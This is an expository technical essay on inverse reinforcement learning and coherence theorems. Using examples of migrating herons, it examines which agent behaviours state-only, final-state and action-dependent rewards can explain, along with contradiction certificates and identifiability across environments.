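With a finite horizon, it can be optimal for an agent to act differently in the same state on different dates. Suppose a heron gets a reward of 1 for each day it stays in the north and 5 for crossing to the south. Staying in the south pays nothing, and crossing back costs 10. With an infinite horizon and a discount factor of 0.9, staying in the north forever is worth 10, so the heron never crosses. With a ten-day horizon and the same reward, its strictly optimal plan is to stay for nine days and cross on the tenth. On the last day, crossing pays 5 and staying pays 1. On the day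 before, waiting is worth 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, more than the 5 for crossing at once.

Q now depends on how many steps remain, and *Average-Cost Markov Decision Processes with Weakly Continuous Transition Probabilities* (2012) gives the standard equations for computing it backward from the end, one step at a time. History still doesn't matter, since *First-order sensitivity of the optimal value in a Markov decision model* (2019) cites the known result that agents with memory can't do better than agents whose choices depend only on the state and the date. For example, two herons with the same reward are on the north bank with three days left. If one stays and the other crosses because of what happened earlier, the two actions must have the same Q-value.

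A deadline also can't explain every change in behavior over time. The migrating heron's way of fishing doesn't affect where it goes, so it should choose whichever way gives more reward this season, however many seasons remain. If it fishes by day one summer and by night the next, the two must give equal reward, even if the bird has only a few seasons left.

Cao and colleagues show how much a reward that stays constant over time restricts an entropy-regularized agent's behavior before a deadline. If the observer knows what each final state is worth, the agent's choices in the last period determine the differences between the rewards for actions in the same state. In the earlier example with 10 states, 4 actions and 10 periods, this reduces the 40 unknown rewards to 10 unknown numbers, one per state. Those 10 numbers must account for the 270 independent probabilities in the nine earlier periods.

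Cao and colleagues prove that a reward that fits is unique, up to a constant added to all rewards, under two conditions. The agent must be able to reach every state by the same date, and different sequences of actions must lead to sufficiently varied patterns of visits to the states. The migrating heron fails both conditions. Its location depends only on the season, so we can't tell from its choices whether it prefers the river or the coast. But if the heron is entropy-regularized and its reward stays constant over time, it must fish by day equally often every summer. If it does so with probability 80% in one summer and 60% in the next, no such reward fits.

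## What changes when reward may depend only on the state?

If the reward may depend on the action, an observer can explain an agent's choice in one state without affecting the explanation of its choice in another. With a state-only reward, one action can be better than another only because of where it leads. So when an agent goes to one state and could have gone to another, the first must have at least as high a value. The agent may be able to reach the same two states from other states too, so choices made in different states can now contradict each other.

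### A cycle of preferences

Suppose herons fly up a river to one of three forks. At the first fork a heron can go to lake A or lake B, at the second to B or C, and at the third to C or A. The lakes are absorbing states, meaning no action leads out of them. An observer watches many herons that supposedly share one reward and sees them choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

A reward that depends on the action explains this. Skalse and Abate's construction assigns 0 to the herons' usual choices and −1 to all others, which makes the usual choices strictly optimal.

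A state-only reward has to satisfy

V(A) ≥ V(B), V(B) ≥ V(C) and V(C) ≥ V(A),

so all three lakes must have the same value. A heron at lake A receives R(A) every day forever, which is worth R(A)/(1 − γ), so equal values mean equal rewards. The rewards at the forks can be anything, for example 5, −3 and 40, but a heron collects them whichever way it turns. Every state-only reward that fits is therefore trivial, even if it isn't constant.

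The essay *a confusion about preference orderings* spells out the assumption behind arguments like this one: only states can be better or worse, not the route through them or the time at which the agent is there. (The lakes are also where the journeys end, and *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* derives similar constraints for agents that value only the final state.)

Three forks allow eight patterns of choice, and only two are cycles, so most patterns pass. The test becomes much stricter as the number of lakes grows. With ten lakes and a fork for every pair, only about one pattern in ten million contains no cycle.

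### Going around in circles

Whether an agent that travels in a circle has cyclic preferences depends on which other moves it could have made. The heron that crosses the river every day could have stayed on either bank, so each crossing reveals a preference, and a state-only reward can explain the crossings only if the two banks have equal value.

Now suppose the south bank floods every night, so a heron there must leave in the morning. Crossing back no longer reveals anything, because the bird has no alternative. A reward of 1 for each day in the south and 0 for each day in the north makes crossing every day strictly optimal. With a discount factor of 0.9, the south is worth 5.26 and the north 4.74.

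In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) ask which actions are optimal under most state-only rewards. They first set aside behavior that no such reward makes strictly optimal, such as alternating between two states when the agent could stay in either. If the agent can stay in only one of them, a state-only reward can make alternating strictly optimal, because it is the best way to keep returning to the other state.

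*Consistencies as meta preferences* describes someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose, and so will waste a lot of time on taxi rides. If the states are just the three cities and staying put is always possible, a state-only reward makes these rides optimal only if all three cities have the same value.

Suppose the reward is a state-only reward minus a known, positive taxi fare for each ride. Each ride must then improve the traveler's prospects by enough to cover the fare, but the improvements around the circle add up to zero. So no reward of this form fits the behavior, even if ties are allowed.

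According to the essay, the trips make sense for someone who lives in Berkeley, works in San Francisco and spends weekends in San Jose. This person's preferences depend on the time of day and the day of the week, which the list of three cities leaves out.

### The general test

The same reasoning works in any environment. With a state-only reward, the action value is

Q(s,a) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′).

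R(s) is the same for every action in state s, so it cancels when we compare actions. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this cancellation to prove the standard condition for optimality. Each action an optimal policy π takes must maximize the expected value of the next state, Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′).

The converse also holds. Suppose we can assign a number V(s) to every state so that each action π takes maximizes the expected V of the next state. Then set

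R(s) = V(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,π(s)) V(s′).

Because π's action has the highest expected V, this equation is the same as

V(s) = R(s) + γ max over a of Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′).

This is the Bellman optimality equation, which has only one solution for a given reward. So V is the value function of R, and π is optimal.

Some state-only reward therefore rationalizes a policy exactly when, for some V, each chosen action maximizes the expected V of the next state. The rationalization is strict if each chosen action is the only maximizer. Two actions with the same transition probabilities count as one here, because they have the same value under every state-only reward. The agent's choices in states it never reaches don't matter, and we can compute R in those states from whichever action has the highest expected V.

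When the reward can depend on the action, the observer can choose the values V(s) and then choose any positive gap in value between the agent's action and each action it avoids. When the reward depends only on the state, V also determines these gaps. Each gap is γ times the difference between the expected next-state V of the chosen action and that of the avoided action.

Nothing changes if the reward depends only on the state the agent arrives in. The agent then maximizes the expected value of R(s′) + γV(s′), and this sum replaces V in the earlier argument.

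### Patience doesn't matter

The discount factor γ doesn't appear in the condition on V, so whether some state-only reward fits a policy in a given environment doesn't depend on γ, as long as γ is positive. Turner and colleagues prove a stronger result. From any state-only reward and discount factor, they construct a reward for any other discount factor that gives the same optimal policies and value function.

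For example, suppose a heron that can stay on either bank gets a reward of 1 for each day in the south and 0 for each day in the north. With a discount factor of 0.9, the south is worth 10 and the north 9, so the heron crosses to the south and stays there. A less patient heron, with a discount factor of 0.5, has the same values if its rewards are 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 5 in the south and 9 − 0.5 × 10 = 4 in the north.

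An observer who assumes the wrong discount factor will therefore infer the wrong rewards, but will still correctly judge whether any reward exists. The exception is a discount factor of 0. An agent with that discount factor ignores where its actions lead, so every state-only reward is trivial.

### Environments without chance

If every action has a certain outcome, choosing an action amounts to choosing the next state. The observer can list every pair of a chosen next state and one that the agent rejected in its favor. Some state-only reward makes the behavior strictly optimal exactly when this list contains no cycle. (A similar condition for consumers is GARP.)

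A cycle would require V(A) to be greater than itself. If there is no cycle, we can rank the states so that each chosen state is above those the agent rejected for it, and use the ranks as V. Suppose the herons choose lake A over B, B over C, and A over C. Giving A, B and C values of 3, 2 and 1 makes all three choices strictly optimal. With a discount factor of 0.9, daily rewards of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 at the lakes produce these values, and the reward at every fork can be 0.

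The shortest cycle has two steps, and it arises when an agent chooses inconsistently in the same state.

A cycle forces ties only among the states in it. Suppose the herons also reach forks where one branch leads to a fourth lake, D, and they always choose A, B or C over it. The cycle still requires A, B and C to have equal values, but D can have a lower one. A state-only reward then explains why the herons avoid D, but not how they choose among the other three.

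### Ng and Russell's condition

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell stated the test in terms of rewards. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives their theorem as follows: a policy is optimal if and only if, for every alternative action a,

(P_chosen − P_a)(I − γP_chosen)⁻¹ R ≥ 0.

R lists the reward for each state. Each row of the matrix P_chosen gives the probabilities of the next states when the agent takes its chosen action in one state. Each row of P_a gives these probabilities when the agent takes action a instead, and I is the identity matrix. The inequality must hold in every row.

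The policy's value function satisfies V = R + γP_chosen V, so V = (I − γP_chosen)⁻¹ R. Ng and Russell's condition is therefore equivalent to (P_chosen − P_a)V ≥ 0, which means that the chosen action gives at least as high an expected next-state value as action a. The discount factor appears in their condition only because it converts rewards into values.

For the heron that crosses every day, with γ = 0.9, the condition in the north is 0.526 × (R(south) − R(north)) ≥ 0. The condition in the south is the same with the banks swapped, so the two banks must have equal rewards.

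Since a reward of zero everywhere always satisfies the condition, Ng and Russell needed a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit. As The Gradient explains, they preferred rewards that made the chosen action much better than the next best one, but they also penalized large rewards. Linear programming can find the best reward by this standard. It can also test for strict optimality by maximizing the smallest difference in value between a chosen action and an alternative while keeping rewards between −1 and 1, much as in the algorithm of Abel and colleagues.

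### Contradiction certificates

When actions have uncertain outcomes, checking for cycles isn't enough to tell whether a state-only reward can explain the choices. Suppose that at one fork a heron can fly to lake B or ride a storm that carries it to lake A or lake C with equal probability. It chooses B there, but at two other forks it chooses A over B and C over B. These choices contain no pairwise cycle, since A and C both rank above B and the heron never has to choose between A and C.

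No state-only reward makes all three choices strictly optimal, however. To see why, write down how each choice changes the probabilities of reaching the lakes, compared with the option the heron rejected:

| Choice | A | B | C | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B for sure over the storm | −½ | 1 | −½ | 1 |
| A over B | 1 | −1 | 0 | ½ |
| C over B | 0 | −1 | 1 | ½ |
| Weighted sum | 0 | 0 | 0 | |

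If each choice were strictly optimal, each would raise the expected V, and so would their weighted sum. But the weighted changes in probability add up to zero, so the expected V stays the same. The table is a contradiction certificate, a weighted list of choices that can't all be strictly optimal. For the herons with cyclic preferences, each of the three choices has a weight of 1.

Risk aversion can't explain the heron's behavior, because the storm can't take it anywhere worse than B. But a certificate can also rule out behavior that seems natural. One example is the pattern economists call the Allais paradox, where A is excellent, B is good and C is terrible. The heron chooses B for sure over a 10% chance of A, an 89% chance of B and a 1% chance of C. Elsewhere it chooses a 10% chance of A and a 90% chance of C over an 11% chance of B and an 89% chance of C. The first choice raises the probability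 of B by 11 percentage points and lowers those of A and C by 10 and 1. The second choice does the reverse, so the two cancel when weighted equally. A heron might make both choices because it likes certainty, but under a state-only reward, certainty adds no value beyond the average of V.

If no V makes every choice strictly optimal, a certificate exists. This follows from Gordan's theorem, a "theorem of the alternative", which shows that exactly one of two systems of equations or inequalities has a solution. The proof treats each row of changes in probabilities as a point in space and constructs a V when there is no certificate, meaning that no weighted average of these points is zero. The entries of the weighted average closest to zero serve as V. Every choice then raises the expected V, because otherwise we could get closer to zero by giving that choice slightly more weight.

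An observer can use linear programming to look for V or for a certificate. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 30 inequalities in 10 unknown values. If any certificate exists, then one exists with no more choices than there are states, which here means at most 10. Anyone can check a certificate by addition, even if it was hard to find.

Certificates also show which choices must be ties. Any choice with a positive weight in some certificate is a tie under every state-only reward that fits. A single state-only reward can make all the other choices strictly optimal.

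### When the observer has to estimate the probabilities

*On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) describes Ng and Russell's condition geometrically. It represents each inequality as a point whose coordinates are its reward coefficients. A state-only reward can make the policy strictly optimal exactly when zero lies outside the convex hull of these points, which is the set of all their weighted averages. A certificate is a set of weights that, once rescaled to sum to one, makes the weighted average of the points zero.

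If zero lies inside the hull, only trivial rewards fit. The paper's conclusion that no nonzero reward fits is too strong, because a nonzero constant reward turns every inequality into an equality and so always fits.

The distinction between the inside and the edge of the hull matters when an observer has to estimate the transition probabilities. The storm example is on the inside if we ignore the direction of constant rewards. If the storm actually takes the heron to A with probability 51% and to C with probability 49%, weights of 1, 0.51 and 0.49 still give a contradiction.

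A small change in the probabilities would let a reward explain the choices in the Allais example. Suppose the gamble that the heron rejected for a sure B had a 9.5% chance of A and an 89.5% chance of B, with C still at 1%. Values of 1 for A, 0.907 for B and 0 for C then make both choices strictly optimal. Komanduru and Honorio warn that small estimation errors can change the verdict in either direction in cases like this, and that no finite amount of data could settle them.

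For policies that some reward makes strictly optimal, they calculate how much data guarantees that a reward fitted to the estimated probabilities also works with the true ones. The required number of observations grows roughly with the square of the number of states, and halving the chosen actions' smallest lead over the alternatives quadruples it. The guarantee is very conservative. For 10 states, 4 actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and 95% confidence, it requires over four billion observations when the rewards' absolute values add up to 1 and the smallest lead is also 1. Much of this requirement comes from converting values into rewards, which is unnecessary if an observer only wants to know whether a reward exists.

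### Agents that value randomness

For an entropy-regularized agent, how often it takes each action shows how much better one action is than another. A state-only reward must therefore satisfy equations as well as inequalities. Choose one action a₀ for comparison. Cao and colleagues prove that a state-only reward fits exactly when some v solves

λ [log π(a|s) − log π(a₀|s)] = γ Σ [P(s′|s,a) − P(s′|s,a₀)] v(s′)

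for every state s and action a. Once again the reward has cancelled. Neither γ nor λ affects whether a solution exists, as long as both are positive, because changing them only rescales v.

Under these equations, the heron must choose the south with the same probability from both banks, because it can reach either bank from either one and only the destination matters. In the earlier example, it crossed from the north on 80% of days and stayed in the south on 90%. Many action-dependent rewards explain those frequencies, but no state-only reward does. If the heron stayed in the south on 80% of days instead, a reward 1.54 higher in the south than in the north would fit, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9. An observer would need about 100 days on each bank to just distinguish 80% from 90% at the usual 5% significance level.

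Cyclic preferences only force ties for exact maximizers, but they can rule out every state-only reward for entropy-regularized agents. Suppose herons at the three forks choose A over B and B over C, each 80% of the time. Each preference has odds of 4 to 1, so under a state-only reward they must choose A over C with odds of 16 to 1, or about 94% of the time. If they instead choose C over A 80% of the time, no state-only reward fits.

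We can count the restrictions in general. With |S| states and |A| actions, there are |S|(|A| − 1) equations, because the equation for a₀ always reads 0 = 0. The unknowns are the |S| values v(s), but adding a constant to all of them changes nothing, so at most |S| − 1 of them help to satisfy the equations. If the differences in transition probabilities are varied enough to use all |S| − 1 (in the language of linear algebra, if they have rank |S| − 1), the number of restrictions is

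|S|(|A| − 1) − (|S| − 1) = |S|(|A| − 2) + 1.

With 10 states and 4 actions, a state-only reward can account for only 9 of the policy's 30 independent numbers, which leaves 21 restrictions. With two actions there is just one restriction, however many states there are. In the heron example, this restriction requires the bird to choose the south bank equally often from both banks.

Cao and colleagues give a simple way to check the rank when transitions are deterministic. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state. The rank is |S| − 1 exactly when a chain of such links connects every pair of states. In that case, if a state-only reward fits, it is unique up to a constant. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) note in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the same rank condition determines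 whether the behavior of two agents with different discount factors is enough to identify their shared action-dependent reward up to a constant.

A lower rank leaves more restrictions. The rank is lower when part of the state changes regardless of what the agent does, as with Rolland and colleagues' examples of the weather, customer demand and stock prices. Suppose the 10 states combine five places with two kinds of weather. The agent can't influence the weather, so valuing sunny days more than rainy ones doesn't help to explain its choices. At most 8 of the 10 values can then help to satisfy the equations, which leaves at least 22 restrictions. The migrating heron is an extreme case, because the way it fishes has no effect on where it goes next. A state-only reward can't make either way of fishing better than the other, so an entropy-regularized heron would have to fish by day exactly half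 the time.

When no state-only reward fits, Cao and colleagues suggest using least squares to choose the v that comes closest to solving the equations. By that measure, the resulting reward depends on the action as little as possible. For the heron that crosses from the north on 80% of days and from the south on 10%, the reward on either bank is 0.41 lower for crossing than for staying. The heron behaves as if it likes the south and finds every crossing slightly tiring. But a reward for each bank plus a fixed penalty or bonus for crossing could explain any other pair of crossing frequencies strictly between 0 and 100% just as well.

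## What changes when only the final state is valued?

Suppose a heron gets no reward until its last day, when the reward depends only on where it is. John Wentworth and David Lorell study which policies such a reward can explain in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, posted on the AI Alignment Forum in August 2024. They assume that actions have deterministic outcomes, that the horizon is fixed, and that the agent may act differently in the same state at different times.

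If all final states have the same value, every policy is optimal. The theorem concerns policies that are optimal only in this trivial case. According to Wentworth and Lorell, these are exactly the policies whose inconsistent choices link all the final states.

### Working backward from the end

Let u(S) be the value of ending in state S, and let T be the final date. Backward induction gives the value of every state on every earlier date:

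V(S,T) = u(S), and V(S,t) = the largest V(S′,t+1) over the states S′ that the agent can reach from S in one step.

A policy is optimal from every state and date exactly when each of its moves leads to a state with the highest value available.

Wentworth's earlier post *Coherence of Caches and Agents* (April 2024) illustrates this with a game. A player starts with a whole number from 0 to 99 and has ten turns to change it. Each turn, the player can add 2, subtract 1, double the number if it is a multiple of 5, or halve it if it is even and replace it with 3n + 1 if it is odd, where n is the current number. The score depends only on the final number. If the score equals that number, then 97 is worth 99 with one turn left. Under any scoring rule, the value of 23 at one turn must equal the largest of the values of 22, 23, 25 and 70 at the next.

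Someone able to read the values stored in a game-playing program could therefore check them without knowing the scoring rule. A program whose values fail this check could still maximize some score for the final number, although the post concludes otherwise. If all the stored values for turn 6 were twice what they should be, the equations for turn 5 would fail, but the program would still make the same moves.

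### From inconsistent choices to equal final values

The theorem uses only the agent's choices. Suppose herons start from a western or an eastern marsh, and from either one they can fly to valley A or valley B. Valley A leads only to lake X, and valley B only to lake Y. Western herons choose A and eastern herons choose B. If they all share the same final values, the proof goes as follows:

1. The western herons could have gone to B, so V(A) ≥ V(B). The eastern herons could have gone to A, so V(B) ≥ V(A). The valleys therefore have equal values.
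2. Under an optimal policy, a valley is worth as much as the lake that the herons go on to reach from it. So u(X) = u(Y).
3. If other choices force Y to tie with a third lake, Z, then X must tie with Z too. When such links connect all the final states, all of them have the same value.

Step 2 places no restriction on the final values if both valleys lead to the same lake. For the same reason, an agent can often reverse an earlier move and still behave optimally. A heron that wants to end up on the south bank can cross back and forth for nine days, as long as it is in the south after its last move. If it instead received a state-only reward every day and there were no final day, crossing in both directions when it could have stayed would be optimal only if the two banks had equal value.

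Wentworth and Lorell's simplest example is an agent that can move from any state to any other in one step but always stays where it is. Each state must then be at least as good as every other, so all states are equally good.

In that environment, only the last move restricts the values of the final states, because before then the agent can still reach every state. The destinations it chooses on that move, from any state, must all tie for the highest value, and the other states can have lower values. With ten states and destinations picked at random, about one policy in 2,800 requires all ten to tie, and on average a policy requires about 6.5 to tie.

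### A gap in the last step

Wentworth and Lorell also need to show that if inconsistent choices don't link all the final states, some unequal values fit the policy. They put states that must have equal values in the same class, rank each class above those the agent rejected in its favor, and use the ranks as values. This works only if the preferences between classes contain no cycle. They argue that any cycle "would be another inconsistent preference". But they define an inconsistent preference as one between two options that are both available from each of two states, and a cycle need not contain such a pair.

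*Coherence of Caches and Agents* gives a counterexample. An agent with a cookie swaps it for a carrot, an agent with a carrot swaps it for a pizza, and an agent with a pizza swaps it for a cookie. The only alternative each time is to keep what it has. With one step left, the agent never faces the same pair of foods from two different states, so it never chooses inconsistently between two options. Yet these swaps are all optimal only if the three foods have the same value.

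With two steps left, the agent can reach all three foods from any of them, and which one it ends up with depends on where it starts. If we count options that are several steps away, the agent chooses inconsistently between pairs of foods. More time wouldn't produce this inconsistency in the previous section's herons, which choose lake A over B, B over C and C over A at three forks. They can't leave a lake once they reach it, so no two forks ever offer the same pair of lakes.

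The theorem holds if cycles count as inconsistencies. To see this, draw an arrow from X to Y whenever the policy leads from some state and date to X, but a single different move, followed by the policy's usual moves, would have led to Y. The policy is optimal exactly when no arrow points to a final state with a higher value. If the arrows lead from every final state to every other, all the values must be equal. If they don't, pick a state X from which they fail to reach some other state. Give a value of 0 to X and to every state the arrows reach from it, and 1 to the rest. No arrow leads from a 0 to a 1, so the policy is optimal for unequal values. (Final states that the agent can never reach don't count, since their values don't matter.)

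*Coherence of Caches and Agents* also considers a stricter standard, under which an agent must randomize whenever its best options tie. A deterministic policy then can't pass just because everything has the same value, but the standard also rules out sensible behavior. For example, a heron with two days left that wants to end up in the south can cross today or tomorrow, but it fails the standard if it always crosses today.

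### Why earlier rewards must be zero

Now suppose the herons from the two marshes get a reward of 2 for visiting valley A, while lake X is worth 3 and lake Y is worth 5. Going through either valley is then worth 5, so both groups choose optimally. For both choices to be optimal, the valleys must still be worth the same, but the reward in A makes up for the difference between the lakes.

If the reward may also depend on the action, even the valleys don't have to tie. Giving each heron a reward of 1 for its usual flight from the marsh makes all their choices strictly optimal, as long as the values of the lakes differ by less than 1. Wentworth and Lorell point out more generally that, with enough freedom to choose earlier rewards, any policy is optimal for some nontrivial reward.

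A reply in the comments on *Coherence of Caches and Agents* shows how to find rewards before the final state that produce any value function V. The reply's formula has a reversed sign. Once corrected, it gives the undiscounted version of the trivial rewards from the first section, so explaining a particular policy still requires a penalty for the actions the agent avoids.

Another commenter asked whether the theorem could allow a reward at one intermediate date if later states recorded what had happened then. The reply was that it could, and that the theorem extends to sparse rewards in general but needs plenty of "empty space" where the reward is zero. For example, if only the visit to valley A carries a reward, the herons' choices after that date restrict the final values just as before.

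Wentworth later used the theorem to answer *What do people mean when they say that something will become more...* (2025), a post about the phrase "utility maximizer". Its complaint is that the chess program Deep Blue counts as no less rational than Stockfish if each program's utility function is just a table of the moves it prefers. Such a table rewards moves, which the theorem doesn't allow. Wentworth replied that the theorem "somewhat" justifies taking the phrase to mean that a system is concerned with future states.

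### Agents that are almost optimal

Wentworth and Lorell say that the theorem extends easily to agents that come within ε of the best achievable value. An inconsistent choice between A and B then means their values are within ε of each other instead of equal.

These differences can add up along a chain. Suppose ten lakes lie in a row, and a heron can move at most one lake a day but always stays where it is. With one day left, neighboring lakes must have values within ε of each other, so the best and worst lakes can differ by up to 9ε. A longer horizon makes the test stricter. With nine days left, a heron at the worst lake could reach the best one, so no two lakes can differ by more than ε. But if the heron may lose up to ε at every step, an alternative the post mentions, the limit stays at 9ε for any number of days.

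The size of ε is meaningful only relative to the final values, because dividing all of them by 1,000 also divides every loss by 1,000. With nine days left, a heron that stays at the worst lake loses the full difference in value between the best and worst lakes. So unless all the lakes are equally good, this policy is as bad as possible from at least one starting point.

### Chance and hidden states

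The post describes adding chance to the transitions as easy but of limited interest. Backward induction still works with expected values, but looking for cycles is no longer enough. In the previous section's storm example, the heron's choices contain no cycle, yet if only the final lake matters, they imply that all three lakes have equal value. An observer therefore has to look for contradiction certificates instead.

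Hidden states are a bigger problem, one that Wentworth and Lorell say destroys the proof. Suppose lake A is frozen this year, which is rare. A heron that has seen the ice flies to B, while one that hasn't flies to A. Both birds are at the same fork in the same true state of the world, but each choice can be strictly optimal given what the bird knows. The first step of the proof fails because the value of going to A depends on the heron's beliefs as well as the state. The agent may also gain from leaving itself information for later, and an observer would have to infer its beliefs along with its values.

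### Routes that never meet

The theorem requires observing the agent's choices from many starting points. If an observer sees a heron make only one journey, assigning a value of 1 to the place where it ended and 0 to everywhere else always makes that journey optimal.

Steve Byrnes pointed out in the comments on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* that the test also rules nothing out when the agent always starts in the same place and no two routes lead to the same state. Wanting to reach a given end state then explains the whole path to it. In such an environment, final values can make any deterministic policy strictly optimal, even in states that the agent never reaches. One way is to value each end state at minus the number of times the route to it departs from the policy. From any state, following the policy adds no further departures, while every other route adds at least one.

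A comment on *Coherence of Caches and Agents* applies this to language models. If the state is the text so far and each action adds a token (a word or part of a word), no two routes lead to the same text, so every language model is coherent in this environment, according to the comment. That holds for a model that always picks its most likely next token. A model that samples with positive probability on every token can be an exact maximizer only if all final texts have the same value. If the model is instead an entropy-regularized maximizer, the values can differ, with each text's value equal to λ times the logarithm of its probability.

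Wentworth called Byrnes's exception "technically correct" but noted that the theorem assumes an agent that sees the whole state. Byrnes thought the exception mattered little in practice because, as far as anyone can measure, the real world offers many routes to the same result. For example, someone who cares only about what a history ledger contains in 2050 could do anything for 25 years and then hack into the ledger.

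### Does the theorem assume its conclusion?

A commenter, keith_wynroe, objected that the theorem assumes most of what it should prove. Coherence theorems usually start with an agent's preferences and prove that a utility function represents them, whereas this one starts with an agent that maximizes given values for outcomes. Wentworth replied that the post's starting point is optimization of something far away, and its question is whether a given policy could be doing that. The commenter accepted this and admitted to having misunderstood the post's scope. On this reading, the theorem is a test that a policy can fail, and it gives no reason to expect capable agents to pass.

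The post also claims that a strategy must be coherent to be "non-dominated", meaning that no available alternative beats it by the agent's own preferences. *There are no coherence theorems* disputes claims of this kind, arguing that none of the theorems usually cited show that agents must either maximize expected utility or risk choosing dominated strategies.

The toy theorem doesn't show this either. Suppose a heron stays at whatever lake it is on because it can't compare the lakes. Whatever unequal final values we assign to the lakes, this policy loses value from at least one of them. But the heron doesn't have such values, and it never passes up a lake it considers better. Wentworth and Lorell answer that coherence concerns revealed preferences, which an agent usually has even if some other notion of preference describes it better. That is enough for a test of behavior, but it doesn't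 show that the heron is mistaken.

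## What can choices across several environments rule out?

In one environment, an action-dependent reward can explain any stationary, deterministic policy by rewarding the agent for whatever it does. A second environment makes this harder if the agent behaves differently there, because the same reward must explain both policies.

An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of where it leads. An observer who sees choices in only one environment can attribute more of that value to one part and less to the other. If the transitions change while the reward stays the same, only the value of where an action leads can change.

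### A fork with shifting channels

Suppose a river splits into a left and a right channel, and each leads to lake A or lake B. A heron that reaches a lake stays there for good. Landslides redirect the channels every winter, and an observer records which channel the herons follow in spring. The birds share one reward and know where the channels lead. If their choices are strictly optimal under a reward that depends on the state and the action, they imply the following:

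| Year | Left leads to | Right leads to | Herons take | Implication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | right | r(right) + γV(B) > r(left) + γV(A) |
| 2 | B | A | right | r(right) + γV(A) > r(left) + γV(B) |
| 3 | A | A | left | r(left) + γV(A) > r(right) + γV(A) |

Adding the inequalities for years 1 and 2 cancels the values of the lakes and leaves r(right) > r(left), but year 3 implies the opposite. The three choices therefore form a contradiction certificate, with weights of 1, 1 and 2. If we allow ties, the two channels must have equal rewards and the two lakes equal values, so the herons were indifferent every year.

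A single reward can explain any two of the three years. A preference for the right channel explains years 1 and 2. For years 1 and 3, we can set r(left) to 1 and r(right) to 0 and make lake B worth 2 more than lake A after discounting. The herons then prefer the left channel, but in year 1 they take the right one to reach the better lake. Swapping the lakes' values explains years 2 and 3.

A reward that also depends on the next state can explain all three years, because reaching A by the left channel can then have a different reward from reaching A by the right channel. The herons' choices imply this ranking of the four possible trips, from best to worst: right to B, left to A, right to A, left to B. If the lakes are equally good, rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for these trips make every choice strictly optimal.

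Suppose that in year 4 both channels lead to B. The ranking puts "right to B" first and "left to B" last, so the herons should go right. If they go left, the four preferences form a cycle, and even a reward that depends on the next state can explain them only if it ranks all the options in the cycle equally.

The four years allow 16 patterns of choice. A reward on states, actions and next states can make 14 of them strictly optimal, all but the two cycles. A reward on states and actions can do this for only six, partly because it requires the same choice in years 3 and 4. Under a state-only reward, the herons are indifferent in years 3 and 4, and in years 1 and 2 they must switch channels to reach the same lake.

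### Agents that never adapt

Herons that went right every year would have passed the test, because a reward of 1 for going right would explain their choices. More generally, a reward for following a policy makes that policy optimal whatever the transition probabilities are, so the same reward can explain an agent that follows the policy in every environment. An observer can therefore rule out action-dependent rewards only if the agent's policy changes between environments.

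State-only rewards don't have this loophole, as an example by Abel and colleagues shows. An agent begins in a start state and moves to state 1 or state 2 with equal probability, whatever it does. In one environment, action 1 then keeps the agent where it is and action 2 moves it to the other state. In the other environment, these effects are reversed. The task is to take action 1 in state 1 and action 2 in state 2. In the first environment, this means settling in state 1, so a reward of 1 for state 1 and −1 for state 2 works. In the second, it means settling in state 2, so state 2 needs the higher reward. Each environment has a suitable state-only reward, but no single one works in both.

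Abel and colleagues suspected that similar cases exist for rewards that depend on the action or the next state. For sets of acceptable policies, no such cases exist if every policy visits every state. Then, if a set has a suitable reward in one environment, the third section's reward of 0 for good actions and −1 for all others works for it in every environment.

But the suspicion is correct for orderings of policies, another kind of task they study. Suppose herons at the fork also decide whether to fish by day or by night once they reach a lake. We want a reward under which left is better for birds that fish by day and right is better for birds that fish by night. If left leads to A and right to B, lake A's advantage over lake B must be greater by day than by night. If the channels are swapped, it must be greater by night. A reward can produce the ordering we want in either arrangement alone,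 but no reward can do so in both, even one that depends on the next state.

Checking whether several environments can share a reward takes little more work than checking one environment. Abel and colleagues put the constraints from all the environments into a single linear program, which either finds a reward that works in every environment or shows that none exists. An observer can use the same method when the policies differ across environments, because each policy's value is linear in the shared rewards.

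### Why the next state matters only across environments

In a single environment, letting the reward depend on the next state doesn't explain any more behavior, because only the reward's average over next states matters. Across environments, that average can change, as the fork shows. In year 1 the left channel always leads to A, so the reward for taking it to B doesn't affect the average. In year 2 the left channel always leads to B, so that reward alone determines the average for going left.

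Skalse and colleagues call any change to the rewards that preserves these averages an S′-redistribution. Such a change cannot be detected in the environment where the averages stay the same, but it can have almost any effect elsewhere. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a learned reward is essentially unconstrained in a new environment wherever the transition probabilities differ.

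For example, suppose crossing the river always succeeds in one environment and fails half the time in another. We can make the average reward for crossing −2 in the first environment and 5 in the second by assigning a reward of −2 to a successful crossing and 12 to a failed one. Any other pair of averages is possible too, because the two different probability distributions give two independent equations for the two rewards.

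If every action in every state has different transition probabilities in two environments, then for any pair of deterministic policies, one for each environment, a single reward that depends on the next state can explain both. To construct it, we first choose an action-dependent reward for each environment that explains its policy. We then solve for next-state rewards whose averages under each environment's transition probabilities equal those action-dependent rewards. The same method works for more environments as long as the transition distributions for each action in each state are linearly independent across environments, which is possible only if there are no more environments than states.

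Restrictions eventually appear as environments are added. With 10 states and 4 actions, a reward on states, actions and next states consists of 400 numbers. Potential shaping can change the reward in 10 independent ways, one per state, without changing the agent's choices in any environment with the same discount factor. That leaves 390 independent ways to change the reward that could affect behavior. An entropy-regularized agent's policy provides 30 independent numbers per environment, so 13 environments provide 390, and restrictions must appear by the 14th. If the reward depends only on the state and the action, they appear in the second.

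### Two environments and an agent that randomizes

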